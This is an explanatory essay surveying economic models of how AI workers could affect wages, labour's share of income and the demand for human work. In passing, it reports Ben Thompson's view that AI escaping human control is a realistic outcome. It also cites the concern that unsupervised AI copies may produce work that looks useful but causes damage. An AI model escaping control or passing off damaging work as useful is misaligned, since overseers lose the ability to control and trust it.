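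Suppose AI capital grows by 1% while physical capital and working hours stay the same. If s is AI's share of the combined income of labour and AI, output rises by (1−α)s percent and labour's share falls by ρs percent. The wage changes by the difference, (1−α−ρ)s percent. Labour's share therefore falls whenever σ is above 1 (ρ > 0), but the wage falls only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3 (ρ > 1−α).

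The table gives the effects of 10% more AI capital. Yango uses a σ of 2. The other rows apply the same formulas, and s is 0.206 in every row.

| σ | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| 4 | +1.4% | −0.2% | −1.5% |

The changes in labour's share are relative, so in the middle row it falls from 53% to about 52.5%.

The threshold of 3 depends on physical capital staying fixed, so that adding AI workers leaves each worker, human or artificial, with fewer buildings and machines. If investors added enough physical capital to keep its return constant, the same formula would give rising wages at any finite σ. Wages are therefore most at risk when the number of AI workers grows faster than everything they work with.

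Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible, since most estimates for capital and labour lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and even unusually high ones reach only about 1.3. But Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce, and estimates from past machines are a weak guide to AI workers.

### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute wealth, and Trammell and Patel think AI will make that claim true.

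Albrecht points out that estimates of σ are well below 1, so more capital should lower its owners' share. Trammell and Patel agree about the past but disagree with Albrecht about whether AI will change σ. Albrecht argues that even if σ rises above 1, labour's share reaches zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or if capital grows without limit.

For capital to grow without limit, each additional dollar invested must always earn more than its owner requires. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year as better models replace it, and savers might want another 3% for waiting. The return would then have to stay above 33% a year forever.

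In Trammell's formula with a σ of 2, the return on an extra dollar of capital falls towards a minimum as capital accumulates. Investors stop adding capital once the return drops to 33%. If the minimum is 40%, the return never falls that far, so investment continues and labour's share shrinks towards zero. If the minimum is 25%, investment eventually stops. Capital's share then settles at 25/33, or 76%, and workers keep 24%, which is far below today's level of around 60% but well above zero.

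Rapid obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than Albrecht's figure of 33% suggests. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more work per dollar, so each new dollar invested also produces more. Hanson's 2001 model accounts for this. In it, computers lose 29% of their value each year and investors demand compensation for the loss, yet the number of machine workers keeps growing. If progress slowed, hardware would hold its value longer. Albrecht acknowledges that faster progress both discourages and encourages investment, and nobody knows which effect will be stronger.

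### Whether machines could replace everyone

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson rejects as implausible the premise that AI could do everything people do and still remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. He thinks AI escaping human control is more realistic, and he expects ideas about property to change if machines do make everything abundant.

Either development would change who receives the income from copies, but neither gives an employer a reason to pay a person more than a copy costs. Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owns the robots if they could satisfy every material desire. It would matter to anyone whose only income is wages, because copies need chips and electricity, and their owners will not run them for free.

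Thompson argues from history that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1% do now, yet people moved into factory and office jobs that nobody could have imagined beforehand. This is good evidence that people find new things to pay for, but weaker evidence about who will do the work, since farm machines could not do the new jobs. Thompson accepts that AI could well replace those jobs too. His remaining reason for optimism is that people will want some things from other people, even when a machine can make them.

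## The case that the tasks AI cannot do will hold up human wages

People may also keep well-paid work because AI cannot do some of the tasks that businesses need. These tasks are called weak links because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this idea in 1993. According to the blog Conversable Economist, he was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold had made its rubber seals brittle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones later asked what AI would do to an economy with weak links.

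In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones expects AI to transform the economy more than any other technology of the modern era, but slowly. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, according to a Chinese translation of the essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026).

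If this view is right, output would stay finite even if a company could run unlimited copies of an AI worker for free, and most of the income would go to whoever did the tasks the copies could not do.

### What unlimited copies would add

Jones and Tonetti use the formula for combining tasks with any number of them:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Yₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

They set σ below 1, which makes the exponent (σ−1)/σ negative. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes

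1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

If Y₁ grows without limit, 1/Y₁ shrinks to zero, but the other terms don't change, so Y remains finite. Travel times add up in the same way. If a journey consists of a six-hour flight and a one-hour taxi ride, even an instant flight would only cut it from seven hours to one.

The gain depends on how much income the unlimited tasks used to receive. In a competitive economy, a task's share of income equals its term's share of the sum inside the brackets. Suppose the tasks that AI takes over receive a share s. When their output becomes unlimited, their terms disappear and only 1−s of the sum is left. If the supply of everything else stays the same, then

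new output / old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At a σ of 0.5, this is 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If cognitive work receives 35% of income, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by about 54%. The table gives the increase in output for other values.

| Share of income (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
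|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 35% | 11% | 20% | 54% | 264% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The same amount of AI could therefore raise output by a tenth or more than triple it, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft sets σ at 0.3, below most estimates for capital and labour, which also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines. A later version uses 0.2, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic, Bayesian Investor.

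Higher output does not necessarily make workers better off. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an economy earns $100 billion. People in cognitive jobs receive $35 billion, an equal number of people in other jobs receive $30 billion, and the owners of buildings and ordinary machines receive $35 billion. AI then does all the cognitive work for free.

| Stage | Total income | All workers | Owners of buildings and machines |
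|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 billion | $65 billion | $35 billion |
| Cognitive workers lose their jobs and stay idle | $154 billion | $71 billion | $83 billion |
| They all move into the other jobs | $200 billion | $60 billion | $140 billion |
| Investors double the buildings and machines | $308 billion | $142 billion | $166 billion |

In the second row, people in the other jobs earn more than twice as much as before, while the former cognitive workers earn nothing. In the third row everyone works, but average pay is about 8% lower than at the start because twice as many people share the same trucks and hospitals. These are now scarce relative to workers, so their owners earn four times as much as before. That gives investors a reason to build more of them, and by the last row average pay has more than doubled. Weak links can raise wages a great deal in this economy, but most workers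 may have to wait for that investment before their pay rises.

### How much growth came from giving machines new tasks

Jones and Tonetti used the same model to estimate how much of America's past growth came from automation. They studied growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in capital and labour. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business from 1950 to 2023. They also covered agriculture from 1950 and four industries from 1987 to 2017.

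Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, all of which people could do in principle, and then estimated, decade by decade, how much of each task machines had taken over. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

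When machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them and get more of each done, even if nobody becomes more skilled. With σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year should raise measured labour productivity by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. It actually rose by 2.3%, which leaves roughly −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of growth. Better machines must therefore account for almost all of the 1.2%. Since capital received only 35% of income, machines must have improved at their tasks by about 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs.

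This calculation assumes that machines tend to first take over the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as walking, are hard for machines, and vice versa. People are slow at long calculations, so calculating required a lot of labour and machines took it over early. If machines had started with tasks that used little labour, automation would explain less of the growth.

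Jones and Tonetti then estimated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. By 2023 machines would have been about fourteen times as good at their old tasks, relative to people, but at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and receive less of the economy's income, so further improvements add little. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, whereas it actually reached 42%.

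A firm gains nothing at the moment it replaces a person with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving, so the date at which automation stops matters. Stopping it in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57% of later productivity growth in the car industry, and at least 50% in retail and software.

The 87% also depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, they improved barely faster than people, and automation explains almost none of the growth. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They put the share of growth lost at essentially 100% in that draft, and in the March draft they warned that the numbers could change again.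 They released a further version in November 2026.

If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the idea of weak links, since even machines fourteen times as good would have achieved little without taking on new tasks. But it also means that most growth came from machines taking over tasks from people. American workers could still prosper because enough tasks remained for them.

### Why computers receive so little of the economy's income

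Computers offer a more direct test of what happens when something becomes extremely cheap. If σ is below 1, firms should spend less on computing as its price falls, because cheap computing cannot easily replace the other things they need. For example, if the price falls by 95% and firms use ten times as much computing, they spend half as much on it as before.

American data since 2000 fit this. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Charles Jones (2025) gave lower figures but described the same rise and fall. He suggested that AI could follow this path and become so productive that its price falls and its share of income stays small.

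The earlier rise fits the model too. Computers' share of income rises when they take over new tasks and falls when they get cheaper at their existing ones. After 2000, prices fell faster than computers took over new tasks. An AI worker that moved into many occupations within a few years could raise the share, at least for a time.

The share of income that computers lost did not go to labour. Capital as a whole took 33% of private business income in 2000 and 42% in 2023, so labour's share fell from 67% to 58% while computers' share was also falling. Computers are good evidence that a machine can be used everywhere without its owners taking most of the income, but they do not show that the rest goes to workers.

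### Why workers might want AI to be far better than they are

Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that workers gain most when AI vastly outperforms them at the tasks it takes over. His main example is farming, where machines took over nearly all the work. Yet real income per American worker has grown about 25-fold since the late eighteenth century, and labour still receives about two thirds of national income.

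Benjamin Jones concludes that an economy spends most of its money on the things it does badly. Combine harvesters are so productive that corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If farmers gave their corn away, the chips would be only 2.5% cheaper. The rest of the price pays for transport, storage, packaging and retail, where people still stock the shelves and change the tyres on the trucks.

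The two-task formula, with σ at 0.5, shows why a small price advantage for AI is worse for workers than a large one. Suppose half of all workers do each task, and unlimited AI workers then become available for the first task at a fixed price below what people charge. The labour share in the table assumes that everyone moves to the second task. The last column shows what someone would earn by staying in the first.

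| Price of AI compared with a person | Labour share | Pay in the second task | Pay in the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% lower | 53% | 111 | 90 |
| 75% lower | 75% | 225 | 25 |
| 99% lower | 95% | 361 | 1 |

When AI is only slightly cheaper than human labour, firms spend nearly half their money on it, and workers who have moved to the second task earn 11% more than before. When AI costs 99% less, firms use far more of it but spend little on it, and the same workers earn more than three times as much as before. A person who can't move to the second task would much rather compete with the AI that is only slightly cheaper.

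Benjamin Jones acknowledges that the argument depends on displaced workers finding other jobs, and that they may not if change comes quickly. In 1830, English farm labourers who had lost their winter work to threshing machines broke the machines and burned buildings in the Swing riots. There were few or no riots where labourers had other work. AI workers could spread much faster than threshing machines did.

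Benjamin Jones expects AI to be much cheaper than people wherever it can do the work, because electricity costs less than wages. But AI's price will fall with its cost only if suppliers compete. If the only company with a capable model charged 90% of a human wage, workers would be in the second row of the table, however good the AI was.

The same reasoning applies within a single job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Charles Jones explains this by pointing out that radiologists do more than read scans. If AI takes over three quarters of the tasks in a job, the people who do the rest can become more valuable, but pay falls if it takes over every task, as self-driving cars may do to Uber drivers. Radiologists are only one occupation, and growing demand for medical care could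 also have raised their pay.

### When the last weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that seem likely to stay human for several decades:

- helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night
- rewiring a renovated building
- running a kindergarten class
- negotiating a delicate business deal

Labour's long-run share of income depends on whether any tasks remain that AI cannot do. Balsinde's seminar summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), describes three outcomes. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero. If people keep a small, fixed set of tasks for ever, machines become so plentiful that labour's share rises to 100%. If the human tasks keep dwindling but never run out, labour keeps about two thirds of income.

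A worker could not tell from economic growth which of these three cases is coming. In simulations where AI continues past trends, Jones and Tonetti found that income per person follows almost the same path in all three for about 75 years.

A small set of human tasks can support high wages only if there are enough machines. In Korinek and Suh's example, where the stock of machines is fixed, people who kept 10 of 110 tasks earned no more than before automation.

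The speed of automation also matters. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, half of them are gone in about 34 years, compared with just over three years at 20%. Jones and Tonetti base their slower rate on the past, but the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. The blogger expects that by around 2030 robots will have general human abilities and AI will outperform people at whichever of the listed tasks growth requires. Extending AI's recent progress on cognitive tests to physical work, as this forecast does, is a large step.

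The model also leaves out new kinds of work. Every task in it must be one that people have always done, such as tilling the soil, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and later with a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti likewise asked ChatGPT for tasks that already existed 75 years ago. They left out new tasks partly because, when every task is essential, adding another can reduce output. Their estimates therefore cannot show whether people gain new tasks as fast as they lose old ones, which determines labour's share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

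Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), argues that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise the productivity of machines across all tasks at once, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the most money is. This is a serious problem for the argument that weak links will protect wages, because the better the last human tasks pay, the more a company can earn by automating them.

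Coey also proposes adding AI workers to the model as a third input, next to people and ordinary machines:

output of a task = ψₖK + ψₗL + ψ_dD

Here K, L and D are the amounts of machinery, human labour and digital labour used in the task, and each ψ is the productivity of the corresponding input. Unlike the human workforce, D grows with investment. If ψ_d is above zero for every task, no weak link must always depend on human labour, and enough investment in AI workers can raise the output of any of them. Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for this outcome, since machines may become able to do every task. Coey's version therefore mainly changes how soon this outcome might happen, but Coey has not calculated a date.

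Another of Coey's suggestions is more favourable to workers. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task alone. If people and AI did the bottleneck tasks together, better AI could make a nurse or an electrician more productive at tasks that machines cannot do alone.

Weak links can also be resources rather than people. Bayesian Investor expects limits on growth to remain after 2030 but thinks most of them will be things like energy. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Under the formula, income goes to whatever is scarce. If that is a power station or land, its owner receives the income, and wages need not rise even if σ is as low as Jones and Tonetti believe. Restrepo expects computing power to be the scarce resource. He uses the word "bottleneck" differently, for work that growth cannot do without, whether people or computers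 do it.

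## The case that scarce computing power will set human wages

Suppose developers learn to do every kind of valuable work with computers, so that no human weak link remains. Restrepo argues that people would still earn wages, because the chips and electricity needed to run one more copy could always be used for something else. A person who does an hour of work frees the computing power that would otherwise have done it, and the person's wage would equal the value of what that computing power produces elsewhere.

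The paper discloses on its first page that Restrepo joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how economists judge AI's effect on workers. Anyone can check the proofs, but the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of assumptions.

### Two ways of doing the same work

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes the amount that gets done as

X = L + Q/α

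where L is hours of human work, Q is the compute that goes into the task, and α is the number of units of compute needed to match one hour of a person's work. If α is 10 for bookkeeping, then 30 hours from bookkeepers and 200 units of compute produce 50 hours' worth of bookkeeping. For work that no computer can do, α is infinite.

Better algorithms lower α, and more chips raise total compute. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work and that compute grows without limit. "Compute" here includes the energy and machinery that computers need for physical tasks.

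A finite α means that enough compute could do the job, though perhaps at great cost. Restrepo applies this even to work that seems to need a human touch. An AI therapist might lack empathy but know the patient perfectly, never get tired and be available at any hour. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that compute could hardly replace athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. They add that the economy could still grow without limit if AI did enough of the other work. But if nothing can replace athletes, the cost of compute cannot cap what they earn.

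### Why machines end up doing all essential work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when people or machines do ever more of it, or if the value of each extra hour of it rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. Hospitality, design, literature and academic economics may be supplementary, since people would value them but could live with a fixed supply.

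In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which says that producers should specialise in what they do best relative to the other things they could do. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, illustrates the principle with a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent on deals earns more than an hour spent typing.

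Smith applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value by handling a medical appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Giving the appointment to the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the human doctor keeps the work even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it.

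This arrangement lasts only while compute is scarce enough. If all new compute went into engineering, engineering would become plentiful while the number of medical appointments stayed the same, and extra engineering would lose value relative to extra medicine. Eventually a gigaflop would earn as much in medicine as in engineering, and AI would start doing both. Restrepo makes this argument for all bottleneck work, since a growing economy cannot keep expanding some essential work while the rest stays fixed. This is consistent with comparative advantage, under which a country much larger than its trading partner may produce both goods and set their relative price.

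The doctor can still find work after that. A human appointment is worth a fifth of an AI appointment, so the doctor saves a fifth of a gigaflop. If a gigaflop earns $1,000, the doctor earns $200.

Smith expects the value of compute to keep rising as society gets richer, which would allow human pay to rise too. But in Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, and so does the wage, except in an extension where AI also does research and better technology keeps raising both. In either case, as the forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, comparative advantage alone does not ensure that everyone who wants a job can find one, or that it pays enough to live on.

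### A wage equal to the compute a worker saves

Suppose that an hour of a bookkeeper's work would take 10 units of compute and that a unit costs $2. No firm will pay the bookkeeper more than $20 an hour, because compute can do the work for that. If a firm offers only $15, a competitor can offer $16 and still save money, so competition pushes the wage up to $20. In general,

wage = A × α

where A is the price of a unit of compute, which equals the value of what that unit could produce elsewhere.

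If better algorithms then cut the compute needed for an hour of bookkeeping from 10 units to 1, the wage falls to $2, provided compute still costs $2 a unit. But the price stays the same only if the improvement is mostly confined to bookkeeping. If every kind of work needed a tenth as much compute, each unit would produce ten times as much, its price would rise to $20, and the bookkeeper would still earn $20 an hour. Workers therefore lose when AI's efficiency improves faster at their job than at other jobs.

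Workers can limit the loss by switching tasks. If the bookkeeper can move to work that a computer would need 6 units of compute an hour to do, the wage falls to $12 instead of $2. Restrepo assumes that people move to the task, among those they can do, that would take the most compute to replace. The best-paid skills would then be those that take the most compute to reproduce, which may not be those that take people longest to learn.

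People can keep doing all supplementary work if hiring them costs less than the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a waiter takes $20 of compute an hour and waiters earn $15, restaurants have no reason to automate the job. But waiters can't earn much more than $20, because restaurants would then switch to machines. Supplementary work may therefore offer people secure jobs, but not wages that keep rising with the economy.

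### Why labour's share goes to zero

Before machines can do all bottleneck work, compute and people may make each other more productive. If output is the square root of compute times labour, for example, doubling compute raises both output and wages by 41%. Once machines can do everything essential, each worker is equivalent to a certain amount of extra compute, and output becomes a sum. Leaving out supplementary work,

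Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is all the compute in the economy and H is the compute that it would take to replace all the workers. Doubling Q now adds to output without raising wages.

Suppose 1,000 workers each save 10 units of compute an hour, and each unit is worth $2. The table shows what happens as compute grows.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
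| 10,000 | $40,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 90,000 | $200,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 990,000 | $2 million | $20 | 1% |
| 9,990,000 | $20 million | $20 | 0.1% |

In the last row, output would fall by only 0.05% if half of the workers stayed at home. Restrepo titled the paper "We Won't be Missed" because an economy like this would barely shrink if people stopped working, whereas today's would collapse.

How soon this could happen depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers can perform about 10^21. By those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match all eight billion people. The threshold could be much lower, because an AI worker can do a job such as accounting without reproducing a whole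 brain. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

### Why total wages might still rise

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any machine could do their work. The proof uses a hypothetical "no-AGI zone", where a representative group of workers produces everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, 1% of the workforce could produce 1% of what the whole economy used to produce. Competitive markets already use workers where they add the most to output, so moving this group into the zone cannot raise total output. Workers' wages equal what they add to output outside the zone, so they must earn at least as much as they would produce inside it. The result applies to total wages, so an individual worker may still lose a great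 deal.

The argument fails if the zone needs something else that is scarce. Suppose that 1,000 farm workers produce $60 million of food a year and pay $10 million in rent for their land, which leaves $50,000 each. If data centres bid the rent up to $40 million, the same output leaves them only $20,000 each. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. But a higher total does not help workers who own no land.

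Smith sees the same danger in the history of horses. Horses could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but keeping them took urban land and people's time, which had both become more valuable for other purposes. When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith called for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

An earlier result on ordinary machines has a similar weakness. Caselli and Manning (2017) showed in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises the average wage if machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Suppose a company produces $100 million of goods a year and its machines cost $30 million a year in interest and wear, leaving $70 million for the workers. If better technology raises output to $110 million with the same people and machines, competition prevents the owners from keeping the extra $10 million,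 so it goes to the workers. Any new machines must add enough output to cover their own cost.

Caselli and Manning assume constant returns to scale, strong competition and a stable interest rate. They warn that most workers could lose even if the average wage rises, and that the owners of a rare earth needed to make robots might receive all the gains. In their 2017 draft, they called it impossible for every type of worker to lose, but in the version published in 2019 they called it unlikely.

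Caselli and Manning exclude robots that are identical to people from their analysis. With such robots, labour would no longer be in limited supply, and they expect wages and prices would fall to zero in the long run. Restrepo's model covers this case, and wages stay above zero in it because compute is limited at any given moment. But Restrepo takes the amount of compute as given and does not model how many chips investors choose to build.

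### Whether wages change gradually or suddenly

Either compute or algorithms can limit progress toward full automation. If compute is the limit, AI may be able to do a job but be too expensive to use. Suppose replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes 10 units of compute, each unit costs $6, and the bookkeeper earns $40 an hour. The compute would cost $60, so the bookkeeper keeps the job. As companies add chips, compute gets cheaper, while automation elsewhere makes the bookkeeper's work more valuable and raises the wage. If the wage and the compute cost meet at $45 an hour, firms begin to automate the job. From then on, the wage follows the price of compute, perhaps falling to $20 an hour over several years.

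In this case, machines first take over the parts of a job that need the least compute, and workers gradually move to the rest. Restrepo shows that wages for a particular skill change gradually, though they may fall for a time, and that total wages rise throughout. This result assumes that more compute in one part of the economy makes labour elsewhere more valuable.

If algorithms are the bottleneck, firms have enough compute but do not know how to use it for the job. A bookkeeper might then earn $50 an hour for the last task that AI cannot do. When a new model can do that task for $20 an hour, every firm with spare chips can immediately run a copy, and the wage drops to $20. In Restrepo's model, wages always drop this way when AI becomes able to do the last task open to people with a given skill. Losing an earlier task can raise or lower their pay.

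Total wages can also fall suddenly in this case. Thompson and colleagues therefore doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The no-AGI zone guarantees only that workers earn as much as they did with no automation. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages climb to a peak and then return to where they started, which would satisfy the guarantee even though workers would lose almost 80% of their peak pay. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

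Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, thinks the present looks more like the sudden case. The article reports that builders on American data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects, and that some electricians earn $260,000. But these workers are building new computing capacity, so their high pay is equally good evidence that compute is the limit.

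### What could keep labour's share above zero

Compute may not grow as fast as Restrepo expects. According to Thompson and colleagues, microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips that run AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If chips stop getting much better, adding compute will require buying more of them, which investors will do only while it is profitable. People could then remain cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades.

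Algorithms have improved faster than chips. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models as much between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Slow progress in chips would therefore delay automation less than the microprocessor figures suggest, unless algorithms also reach their limits.

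Some bottleneck work might also always need people. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy that spends half its income on physical work. If no amount of compute can replace people in that work, labour keeps half of all income however much compute there is. If replacing them only takes a very large amount, labour keeps that share for a limited time. In Bara's example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 12 years and all the physical work after about 92.

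Bara's figures are rough. Bara also wrongly says that Restrepo assumes the same α for all work, when Restrepo lets α differ from task to task and requires only that it be finite. Bara's result that labour keeps a permanent share of income therefore comes from dropping the assumption that AI can eventually do everything.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the need for people to check AI's work could be a lasting bottleneck. If companies run more copies than people can supervise, some of the copies' work may look useful but do damage. The need for human checking would protect labour's share of income only as long as other AI systems could not do the checking reliably.

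### People and copies in the same firm

Restrepo values people's work by the compute it saves but says little about how firms would combine people with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms in which less knowledgeable people attempt routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to experts. Each AI agent uses one unit of compute and can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can. All agents have the same knowledge because they are copies of one model.

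Suppose a solved problem is worth $100, a person or a copy can attempt one problem a day, and answering a request for help takes half a day. There are more copies than people can work with, so some copies work alone. If a copy can solve 85% of problems, a day of its compute rents for $85. A person who can also solve 85% earns the same amount, which matches Restrepo's rule.

The table uses the wage formulas in the 2024 version of the paper, with people's knowledge spread evenly between none and all.

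| Person's ability | Daily pay before AI | Pay if AI solves 42.5% of problems | Pay if AI solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves no problems alone | $36 | $27 | $43 |
| Solves 42.5% | $58 | $43 | – |
| Solves 85% | $100 | – | $85 |
| Solves every problem | $158 | $200 | $200 |

The best experts gain because they can supervise copies of the AI. If the AI solves 85% of problems, one expert has time to help about 13 copies and adds $15 a day to the output of each, for a total of about $200 a day. People who know exactly as much as the AI lose out because copies compete with them directly.

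The least knowledgeable workers lose from a weak AI because it does the same routine work they do and draws the best experts away from helping them. They gain from a strong AI because it gives them cheap advice. With its help they solve 85% of their problems, and they keep $43 after paying for half a day of compute.

The least skilled workers gain even more if AI can only give advice, not do the work itself, though total output is then lower. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to explain why studies of AI assistants often find the largest benefits for the least skilled, while other studies find that firms use AI to replace them.

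### More compute than worthwhile work

All these wages depend on compute having a price. Restrepo ensures that it does by assuming constant returns, so that doubling all work always doubles the value of output. Thompson and colleagues question whether this holds for consumers, who may eventually want no more of something. If the economy ran out of problems worth solving, some chips would sit idle and the price of compute would fall to zero.

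Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, uses Ide and Talamàs's model to work out what would happen if AI could work without people. Everyone who knows less than the AI would lose their job. Those who know more would still handle the problems it cannot solve, but there would be fewer such people each time it improved. The income would go mainly to whoever owns the scarce opportunities, such as a company with customers who need something done.

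Entrepreneurs can prevent this by finding new problems for AI to work on. For each problem, Garicano counts the cost of defining the job, supplying the data and checking the result. In the earlier example, a copy working alone earns $85 a day on average. If preparing each problem costs $60, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until all the compute is in use, and a day of compute rents for the remaining $25. A person as capable as the AI also earns $25 a day. If preparation costs $90, nobody creates new problems, compute becomes free and that person has no work.

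Cheap compute has the opposite effect if every job still needs a person to exercise judgment, take responsibility or do something physical. Human time is then the only scarce input, so all income goes to people, and the gap between the most and least capable workers narrows because free AI makes up for much of the difference. Garicano sees radiology as an example, because legal liability and the variation between real cases still keep a person in every job.

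## The case that people will keep paying for human work

If listeners want to hear a human pianist, a machine cannot fully replace one, however well it plays. Restrepo, by contrast, assumes that compute can replace any worker. Economists who take the demand for human work seriously argue that abundance will increase it, because people who already have plenty of machine-made goods will spend more of their money on what other people do for them.

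Ben Thompson is optimistic partly because he expects people to keep paying for human work. He argues in Stratechery that people will still want human partners, so they will keep spending on courtship and status, where a flawless gift made by a robot wouldn't impress anyone. He also predicts that good AI art will make human art more valuable. Labour was once so cheap that builders could spend thousands of person-years on a cathedral, and Thompson suggests that people could return to such work if machines make labour cheap again. This argument is less comforting for workers, because those jobs would exist only if wages were low.

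### Imas's relational sector

The economist Alex Imas gives a fuller version of the argument in *What will be scarce?* (2026), starting with Starbucks. The technology to automate coffee-making has existed for years, and the company tried running its cafés with more machines and fewer workers. It then decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

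Imas, who works for Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, uses the term "relational sector" for work in which a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for. The sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists and tailors as well as performers. Machines may do most of the tasks in such a job. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas gave the example of a doctor whose only remaining tasks are to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. The doctor's job survives if patients will pay extra to have a person do this.

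Like Thompson, Imas sees a precedent in the movement of workers out of farming. He cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. Richer people want different things, many of which involve other people. The top fifth of American households by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

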